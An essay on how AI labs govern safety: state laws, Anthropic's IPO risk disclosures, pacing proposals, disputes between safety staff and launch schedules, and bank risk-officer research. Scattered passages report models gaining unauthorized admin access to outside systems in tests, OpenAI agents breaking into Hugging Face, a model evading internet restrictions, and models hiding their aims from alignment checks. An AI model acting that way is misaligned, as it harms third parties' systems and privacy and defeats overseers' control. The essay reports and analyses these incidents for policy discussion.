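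Both state laws face federal opposition. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed one to replace these two.

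### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the IPO raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June. Google, Microsoft and Meta have had public shareholders for years, and xAI belongs to SpaceX. OpenAI is the only one of the six labs that isn't listed or part of a listed company.

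OpenAI announced in June that it had confidentially filed draft IPO paperwork with the SEC (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Sam Altman later told Fortune that the company wouldn't rush (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, and it had lowered its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). The draft isn't public yet, so people can't compare OpenAI's warnings to investors with what it tells governments.

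When a company lists its shares, particular people become legally responsible for what it discloses. If the registration statement contains a serious falsehood or leaves out something important, investors can sue the company's directors and the executives who signed the statement, without having to prove that anyone meant to mislead them. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly and reasonably believed the statement. After the listing, the chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify each quarterly and annual report.

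Nobody has to sign as the person responsible for safety. A listed company must announce within four business days when a director or one of a few top executives leaves, but this rule covers a safety leader only if they hold one of those posts or rank among the best-paid executives. Anthropic would have to report the departure of its chief accountant, but it could probably replace its Responsible Scaling Officer without filing anything.

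### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) shows that investor disclosure can reveal safety information. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted more than 90 pages of risk factors. Anthropic admitted that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safeguards. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and read someone's personal information.

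Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights the company's warning that a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment, because Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including its safety research. Anthropic also told investors that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at hiding their aims. A director who signed the filing can hardly treat oversight of these models as a matter for technical staff alone.

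Readers disagree about how candid the filing is. Mills considers its risk factors the most extreme in the history of stock market listings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played the danger down considerably and tried to sound like a normal company. Both assessments make sense. Few companies warn investors about "existential risks to humanity". But Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, and someone reading the filing might guess that it was far lower.

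Long lists of risks also protect the company that writes them. An investor who loses money can't easily complain about a danger that was in the prospectus, so lawyers tend to include everything. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI needs a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. Risk Reports and system cards already partly serve this purpose, but directors don't sign them or face the same liability for omissions as they do with a prospectus.

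### Can shareholders hold the directors to the mission?

A stock market listing makes it much easier for shareholders to sue if Anthropic neglects its duties as a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, shareholders in an unlisted company need at least 2% of the shares to bring such a case, which at Anthropic would have cost billions of dollars. In a listed company, they need only $2 million worth of shares, which an advocacy group with a wealthy donor could afford.

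Winning would still be difficult, because Delaware protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in the outcome. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

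Shareholders could have a better case if the directors had no working system for learning about dangers. In 2019, Delaware's supreme court let a lawsuit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that the board had no process for monitoring food safety, the most important risk in its business. For an AI lab, the equivalent is surely the safety of its models. The duty to monitor such risks applies to private companies too, but a public company has many more shareholders who might sue. SB 53's quarterly briefings could become important evidence, since they would show what the directors knew and when.

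New shareholders can sue Anthropic's leaders but will have little voting power to remove them. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### The 2026 pacing proposals

Existing laws mostly require labs to disclose their plans and keep to them. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies went further in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk then backed his call.

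In November, Amodei outlined a possible law in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It would require frontier labs to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

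The waiting period addresses the danger of AI that speeds up its own development inside a lab, where halting or recalling a release may come too late. The delay would give directors and evaluators time to examine a new model before it helps design its successor.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, had repeated his 2025 accusation of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was using the law to protect itself from competitors. The concern has some merit because Anthropic, which by Mowshowitz's account has $131 billion on hand, can easily pay for tests and evaluators that a new company might not be able to afford. A rule that slows everyone down can also help whoever is ahead. The support of three rival leaders doesn't refute this, since established companies could all benefit from keeping newcomers out.

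But the waiting period is an odd choice for a company seeking an advantage. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have its models increasingly build their successors, and as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A mandatory delay would interrupt that process. He also concludes that Anthropic won't pace its development unless the whole industry does, which suggests why it wants a law. Weeks after the filing, Anthropic paused some releases on its own, so it is willing to accept at least some of the disadvantage.

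Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against expensive testing requirements than against the delay. Congress could answer much of it by exempting smaller developers, as California does with its $500 million revenue threshold. Congress could also require each lab's chief executive and chief risk officer to certify the risk assessment personally, much as chief executives and finance chiefs already do for their companies' accounts.

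## When safety advice conflicts with launch plans

Commercial pressure usually reaches safety staff early, through how much computing power and testing time they get and what happens if they object, so a chief executive rarely needs to overrule a safety officer openly. Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI and Google, partly because many of their former employees have spoken publicly.

### The Superalignment team's computing power

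In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, had four years to solve the problem. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over those four years.

The promise was weaker than it sounded. It didn't cover chips that OpenAI bought later, so if the company's supply doubled, the team's share of the total would fall to 10%. OpenAI also didn't publish a schedule, so it could have held back most of the computing power until the fourth year without clearly breaking the promise.

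In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI never gave the team the computing power it had promised, and that its leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Both of the team's leaders had resigned by then. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024), that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever, who had left a few days earlier, made no such complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely.

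Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. Altman and Greg Brockman then published a longer defense of OpenAI's safety record, but neither reply included a figure for the computing power the team had received. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, saying this would integrate safety more deeply into its research.

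Sutskever was a co-founder and board member when OpenAI made the promise, so low rank doesn't explain the shortage. He lost his board seat in November 2023 after voting to remove Altman, and presumably lost much of his influence too. A budget that depends on one person's influence can disappear when that person loses power.

OpenAI's newer monitoring is harder to deprive of resources because the company requires it for its riskier training runs. A research manager who wants to start one has to provide computing power for the monitoring, whereas Leike had to ask for chips that other teams also wanted. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives the same percentage as the 2023 promise, but here it measures the extra computing power needed to watch a model while it runs.

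Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. But both companies used these resources to control models they already had, while the Superalignment team worked on models that didn't exist yet, a kind of research that is much easier to postpone.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

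OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had to fit their tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. A member of the preparedness team acknowledged that the schedule had been too tight and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

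A spokesperson answered that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the company acknowledged the launch had been stressful. OpenAI said it had tested the model extensively, internally and with outsiders, and had held back some voice and video features for further safety work. That summer it postponed the new voice mode by about a month.

Both accounts could be true, because the Preparedness Framework specified which risks to test for but not how long the tests should take. A week may be enough if a model is clearly harmless, but OpenAI graded GPT-4o's ability to persuade people "medium", the highest grade at which the framework then allowed a release.

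The Wall Street Journal later reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days, and that an analysis after the launch put the model's persuasiveness above OpenAI's limit. If the report is correct, another week of testing might have changed the decision to launch. OpenAI's system card, published three months after the announcement, describes persuasion results that only just reached medium. A difference in wording can't explain the gap between the two accounts.

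Testing times seem to have stayed short. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers got only days with OpenAI's latest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, said OpenAI had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and the company credited automated tests for some of the time saved. Automation speeds up standard tests but helps much less when someone has to investigate an odd result.

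### What OpenAI and Anthropic have postponed

Both companies have also delayed models or training for safety reasons, sometimes at an obvious cost.

| Date | What the company held back | Reason it gave | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | More tests of high-risk areas | Released about three and a half weeks later |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning | Unauthorized actions by its models | Most of it had resumed by September 1 |
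| August 2026 | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models | Monitoring and security needed strengthening | Resumed after two weeks, though the largest run waited until August 28 |
| August 2026 | The release of Astra | Possible Critical hacking ability | Released on September 3 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | It fell short of safety standards in internal tests | Shelved |
| Autumn 2026 | Training of OpenAI's most advanced models | Security needed tightening | Resumed by October 23 |

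In 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download and modify, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported. OpenAI used the time to train copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and released the model after concluding that even those copies stayed below its High threshold. The delay was relatively easy to accept because a free model brings in little money directly and can't be recalled once released.

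In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had done so because of safety concerns. When OpenAI began moving work into more secure systems, which had limited capacity, it gave safety and alignment research priority over other projects for at least a few weeks.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was the clearest case of safety staff affecting a launch, because the company stood to lose a product it was about to release. The news came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The News International reported that OpenAI had also stopped training its most advanced models by early October. It resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI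 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's summer pause shows how little outsiders may know about a pause while it is under way. In mid-August, Anthropic argued that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's announcement that it was pausing some work. Two weeks later, when most of the paused work had resumed, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* disclosed that the company had stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic's two statements don't strictly conflict, since pausing certain kinds of training isn't the same as pausing a model.

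The pauses may also help the companies commercially. Nolan observes that both were preparing to sell shares and seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety, without slowing down so much that customers switched to a rival. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, safety staff have some influence even without a veto, because a lab can't easily replace them.

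Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the industry still lacked serious preventive controls. His criticism fits the table, where most delays followed an embarrassing incident or a test result that was hard to dismiss.

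### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for OpenAI's launches and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, according to ifanr's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信* (2026), a Chinese news report. After resigning, he criticized the company in The Atlantic in October 2026, which meant criticizing a system he had helped to build.

Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He also cited Paul Christiano's warning of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and argued that if Christiano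 is right, labs have to get things nearly right the first time.

Even a small risk adds up over many releases. If each launch has a 1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure over 12 launches is about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²). That might be acceptable if the failure is a chatbot that flatters people too much, but not if it is an AI that helps someone start a pandemic.

OpenAI has made a reasonable case for gradual release since at least 2023. No lab can predict everything that millions of people will do with a model, so some problems appear only in use. Releasing a series of slightly better models also gives governments and the public time to adapt, whereas keeping them secret for years would make the eventual release a much bigger shock. A company can also learn how criminals get around its safeguards while its models are still too weak to do great damage.

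OpenAI's argument for gradual release works well while mistakes stay small enough to correct, but Robinson's becomes more persuasive as models approach abilities that could cause irreversible harm. OpenAI's argument also doesn't cover failures inside the company. Robinson pointed out that OpenAI's controls had failed again after it strengthened them, when a model got around restrictions on internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but didn't automatically shut the model down, which OpenAI had designed it to do. Delaying a public release wouldn't have prevented this, because the model was still in training.

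Robinson proposed running AI companies more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control, a gap the company could fill fairly cheaply.

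The comparison has limits because engineers understand how a reactor can fail much better than anyone understands how an AI system might. Extra layers can help contain a model or detect an attack, but they can't establish whether the model has the goals its developers intended. Robinson recognized this and argued that labs need a new science of alignment before they build much more powerful models.

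OpenAI replied that it was strengthening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. These steps address several of the failures Robinson described, but not his central complaint about the pace of launches.

Robinson thought the main problem was Silicon Valley's overconfident culture and that new rules alone wouldn't fix it. That is probably too pessimistic. People who always have a week to test a model learn to work as though a week is enough, and a minimum testing period would change that habit as well as the schedule.

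### Google's dismissals of Gebru and Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020, they and several other researchers wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their bias and environmental impact. Managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google wouldn't meet her conditions. That December, Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

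Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Gebru had submitted it for internal review only a day before its deadline. Google also objected to an email she sent to colleagues criticizing the company. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai apologized that the episode had led some staff to question their place at Google but did not reverse the decision.

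Google suspended Mitchell for searching her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, then dismissed her in February 2021. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

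Outsiders can check Google's reasons in only one of the two cases. The paper came out in March 2021, so anyone can judge whether its gaps justified withdrawing it. The gaps look like faults that reviewers normally ask authors to correct. Google's account of what Mitchell copied could be accurate, and the copying could be serious, but the evidence is private.

### The contracts that kept former OpenAI staff quiet

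Until May 2024, according to Vox, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to disparage the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence in its handling of AGI, refused to sign. He estimated that the shares he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

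Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and wouldn't do so. He said he hadn't known about the provision, should have known, and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel shares. A chief executive can sign papers without reading every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that he lied. OpenAI apologized, removed the clause and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

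The contracts are stronger evidence than most complaints by former staff because anyone can read them and OpenAI admitted they were wrong. They also make it hard to tell whether researchers who left OpenAI before May 2024 without criticizing it were content or wanted to keep their money.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside AI safety group. OpenAI had placed its safety teams under research management less than three months before the firings.

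A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers broke OpenAI's policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. On October 9, after the researchers published an open letter, the company also described "a significant breach of trust" and argued that its staff couldn't do their work without a high degree of trust, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) and Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said its policies were clear and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

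OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to let each researcher decide alone what to share, because its researchers know things that could help a competitor or a hacker. It may also have good reasons not to publish the details, since publishing them could expose the same information or invade the employees' privacy.

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that they didn't believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and explained each case separately:

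- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the summer's breach. OpenAI was still developing its rules for this work at the time, and he tried to follow them as they then stood. He said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR.
- Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by monitors. He had discussed this with executives and board members, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
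- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied leaking information to the press about AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that they had no motive to do so, because the resulting article had undermined their own work. They warned that colleagues were now afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to let in outside auditors, as it had promised, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to write clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

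The sharpest factual conflict is over whether those rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers say the company was still developing them during the investigation. Dated copies of the policies and the messages in which Balesni consulted his managers would do much to settle this. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but said it mattered a great deal what kind of information the three had allegedly mishandled.

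The researchers had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI gave METR and three other assessors access to its models. The researchers also feared a chilling effect, which is harder to rule out. A researcher who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs will probably hesitate before answering an evaluator's question, even if the dismissals were justified.

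The law offers little protection in a case like this, because California's SB 53 covers warnings to officials and certain people inside the company, but not conversations with a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by letting staff check with a designated person before they share something, much as Anthropic lets employees ask informally about possible violations of its safety policy. That person would need to answer within a day or two, or the channel would become another way to slow evaluators down.

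### What a resignation can show

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. The News International reports that he predicted roughly even odds that smarter-than-human AI would drive humanity extinct, and compares his forecast with one of around 50% by Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. The estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also high, at 10% to 25%, so he and Coxon differed mainly over how likely the disaster is and whether to keep working at Anthropic.

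Coxon's prediction is evidence of what one well-informed person believes, but not of whether Anthropic ignored safety advice on a particular launch. The GPT-4o testing schedule and Leike's complaint about computing power are more useful for judging a company, because both could be checked against OpenAI's records.

Many departures from one group are also more informative than a single one. By August 2024, about half of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left, according to Kokotajlo. Fortune (2024) named eight of them, including the co-founder John Schulman. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. Gizmodo lists further departures up to Heidecke's in July 2026, including that of Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health. When this many experienced people leave, a company loses institutional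 knowledge, even if they all go to better jobs.

Departures can't show how often executives follow safety advice. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, and ten resign and publish essays about being ignored. The other 90 might have changed several launches and be reasonably satisfied. Or 60 of them might agree with the critics but stay for their salary or shares, or because they think a less careful person would replace them. The public would read the same ten essays in both cases.

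People who leave have their own biases. When Robinson's essay was discussed on the forum Hacker News, commenters asked how much money he had made from OpenAI shares, and some called him another person who had found his conscience only after being paid. The money doesn't make his argument wrong, and people with savings can speak out at less financial risk. But former employees may remember the disputes they lost more vividly than the ones they won, and some now run or work for organizations that compete with their old employer or campaign against it.

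Current staff sometimes speak publicly. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, far more than the number of safety researchers known to have left in protest. But OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, so signing it took little courage. The letter shows that many employees wanted a way to slow development, but it doesn't show that they could safely oppose a launch their own managers wanted.

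Labs could have an outside organization run an anonymous survey of the employees who stay. The most useful questions would be about specific events, such as whether a manager shortened a test in the past year or whether someone kept quiet about a risk because a launch was close.

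## Whether a dedicated risk executive changes decisions

AI labs have had senior safety posts for only about three years and publish too little about their decisions for anyone to measure the effect of those posts. Banks have had chief risk officers for much longer, and researchers can use share prices and regulatory filings to track how much risk banks take. These studies suggest that a risk officer with real authority can make a bank safer, but that merely creating the post may have no effect or even increase risk.

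### Banks with powerful risk managers

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American banks bought large amounts of securities backed by risky mortgages. Traders earned bonuses for taking such risks, and risk managers often lacked the power to stop them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks with stronger risk managers behaved differently. They studied the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the banking system's assets.

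The study scored each company on the strength of its risk management. A company scored higher if its chief risk officer was among its five best-paid executives and earned a lot relative to the CEO. The score also depended on whether the directors who oversaw risk had worked in banking and how often their committee met. Pay is a crude measure of power, but it is hard to fake and companies have to disclose it.

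Companies with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the dangerous mortgage securities and had fewer bad loans during the crisis. From 2000 to 2008, a rise of one standard deviation in the score went with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk, which measures how badly a company's shares do on the market's worst days. If both measures followed a bell curve, a company that moved from average to the top sixth for risk management would move from average tail risk to about the safest quarter. A 2012 version of Ellul and Yerramilli's paper, which was published in final form in 2013, covered 1995 to 2010 and again found lower tail risk at companies with higher scores, as well as higher profits relative to assets.

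Risk managers may make a difference by persuading a bank to act early. Bank supervisors had reported that well-managed institutions spotted the danger and began reducing it in 2006, when they could still sell mortgage securities fairly easily. A risk manager who needed another year to persuade colleagues would have been too late.

However, a cautious bank may both promote its risk officer and avoid bad mortgages, without the officer causing the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences in culture. They also used each bank's earlier history to account for the possibility that past risk influenced its later choice of controls. These methods can't fully rule out other simultaneous causes, such as a new CEO who promotes the risk officer and makes the whole bank more careful.

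### Whether the risk officer reports to the board

A chief risk officer who reports to the CEO may have to tell the CEO that their growth plan is too dangerous. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined whether reporting to the board worked better. They collected data on 372 US banks but could establish reporting lines for only 85, mostly larger ones.

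Banks whose risk officer reported to the board did better between July 2007 and December 2008. In one of the main calculations, their shares returned about 24 percentage points more than those of otherwise similar banks, while shares of banks whose risk officer reported to the CEO returned about 28 points less. Simply having a risk officer among the top executives made no significant difference to returns.

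These effects are very large, but only seven risk officers reported to the board and six to the CEO, so one or two unusual banks could have changed the result considerably. Aebi and colleagues measured the banks' structures before the crisis, which means the losses can't have caused the reporting lines. But they acknowledged that some other characteristic of the banks could explain both, and that they had no good statistical way to rule this out.

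They also found that having a board risk committee was associated with worse returns unless the committee met often. The estimates imply that the predicted effect became positive at about seven meetings a year, while the average committee met about four times. The exact threshold is uncertain, but the result fits the idea that a committee needs time to understand what it oversees.

Appointing a powerful risk officer can also look like a mistake for years. Aebi and colleagues warned that a bank with better risk governance might earn less than its competitors in normal times, and that its shareholders might then ask why. An AI lab that holds back a model faces the same complaint, but a later crisis is less likely to show publicly that it was right.

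### How a risk officer can increase risk

In the early 2000s, many banks appointed chief risk officers in response to new rules that followed a series of scandals. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that the banks' use of new and complex derivatives then soared. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a company repays its debts.

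The researchers examined the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Kim Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives, but no more likely to use traditional ones such as futures. This is evidence that banks weren't simply appointing risk officers when they were expanding all their trading, because their use of futures should then have increased as well.

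The university also pointed to JP Morgan, which promoted a chief risk officer in 2002 and increased its credit derivatives more than twentyfold by 2008. That example proves little by itself, because the whole market was booming.

Pernell and colleagues proposed two explanations. One is that risk managers saw their job as helping banks make more money for each unit of risk. They had lost influence during the prosperous 1990s, when few executives worried about disaster, and had won some of it back by promising this help. When banks promoted them, they saw complex derivatives as a good way to keep that promise.

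The other explanation is that everyone else became less careful about risk. A trading manager who knows that a senior executive is managing risk may feel less need to question a dangerous trade. The researchers called this "organizational licensing", by analogy with people who behave worse after doing something that makes them feel virtuous.

Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives, which is hard to explain with this theory. Pernell suggested that Canadian risk officers might have had different professional goals, or that their CEOs and investors might have controlled them better. The job title alone doesn't seem to cause the problem.

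### When the law required the post

Banks choose whether to appoint risk officers, which makes it hard to tell what effect the officers themselves have. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 partly removed that choice. It required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. The officer had to report directly to both the CEO and the committee.

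*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used this law as a natural experiment with 94 banks. It compared banks that had to create the post or committee with banks that already had them. For example, if share prices became 10% less volatile in both groups after 2010, the comparison would show no effect from the new posts or committees.

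The researchers found that bank risk fell after the Dodd-Frank Act, but that risk officers and committees didn't explain the fall. They extended the data to 2018 and summarized the results in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Of 120 statistical estimates, 83% showed no significant effect on risk, 14% showed a significant increase, and 3% showed a significant reduction, a share close to what chance alone could produce.

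This is stronger causal evidence than the earlier studies offer, but it covers only reluctant banks that the law pushed into creating the post. Those banks may have given the new officer little to do. Dodd-Frank also introduced many other rules at the same time, which might have hidden a small effect.

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split. Banks that had to create a board risk committee did not become less risky, but those that had created one voluntarily had lower risk, especially if its members knew the subject well. The voluntary committees were associated with smaller losses on the worst days but more volatile share prices overall.

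The researchers also interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees and concluded that the committees actively monitored managers rather than merely approving what they were given. But tasks required by regulators took up much of the committees' time. As California, New York and the EU ask for more reports, a safety leader at an AI lab could have the same problem.

### Why the bank studies disagree

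Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each study measured.

| Study | What it compared | How it measured the result | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Stronger and weaker risk management | Mainly share price risk, plus risky assets and bad loans | Stronger management went with less risk |
| Aebi and colleagues | Risk officers with different bosses | Share returns and profits in the crisis | Reporting to the board went with better results |
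| Pernell and colleagues | Banks with and without a chief risk officer | Use of particular derivatives | Having one went with more of the riskiest kinds |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Banks that had to add the post or committee and banks that already had them | Mainly share price risk | No clear effect |

Studies define "chief risk officer" differently. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted only executives with "risk" in their title. They noted that Ellul and Yerramilli used a much broader definition, under which every bank in the sample had a risk officer by 2008. Both studies can therefore be right. Among banks that all have someone in charge of risk, those that give this person more power may be safer, while adding the title at a bank that doesn't want it changes little.

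Some strong risk officers reduced risk while others encouraged the use of derivatives, and these findings are harder to reconcile. A bank can hold more derivatives without being riskier overall if it uses them to offset other risks, though that can go badly wrong, as it did in the crisis. The officers' goals probably matter too, because power makes them more effective at whatever they are trying to do, including raising profits.

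### How far this applies to AI labs

The finding about authority probably applies best to AI labs. Ellul and Yerramilli cite an argument that risk management easily becomes caught up in company politics once it moves beyond established quantitative models. Banks have decades of data on loan defaults, while AI labs often have to decide whether an ambiguous test shows that a model is dangerous, so a safety leader's standing within the company may matter even more than a bank risk officer's.

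Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would probably score well on authority, because he is a co-founder and must approve each Risk Report. But he also helps lead research. The bank studies didn't examine risk officers who ran the trading desk, so their findings may not apply to him.

The risk of licensing also applies to AI labs. If a lab announces a prominent head of safety, its researchers may assume that checking a new training method is now somebody else's job. This risk strengthens OpenAI's claim that no single person or team should be responsible for ethics. A lab can reduce it by holding research managers accountable for the safety of their own projects and also having someone else check those projects.

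Labs could also repeat the banks' mistake about what risk officers are for. A safety leader who gains influence by helping products launch on time may start to treat fast launches as the goal. That would please executives, but the leader would mostly be removing obstacles to launches instead of overseeing safety.

The evidence on outcomes at banks applies less well to AI labs. Shareholders lose money when a bank collapses, so a good risk officer protects the owners as well as the public. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, most of the victims would have no connection with the lab. A lab's share price can't show whether its safety leader is preventing that kind of harm, and a year without a catastrophe is very little evidence of whether the risk was 0.1% or 5%.

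### What ethics staff run into

Interview studies from technology companies are closer to the daily work of AI safety staff, though they can't measure how often those staff succeed.

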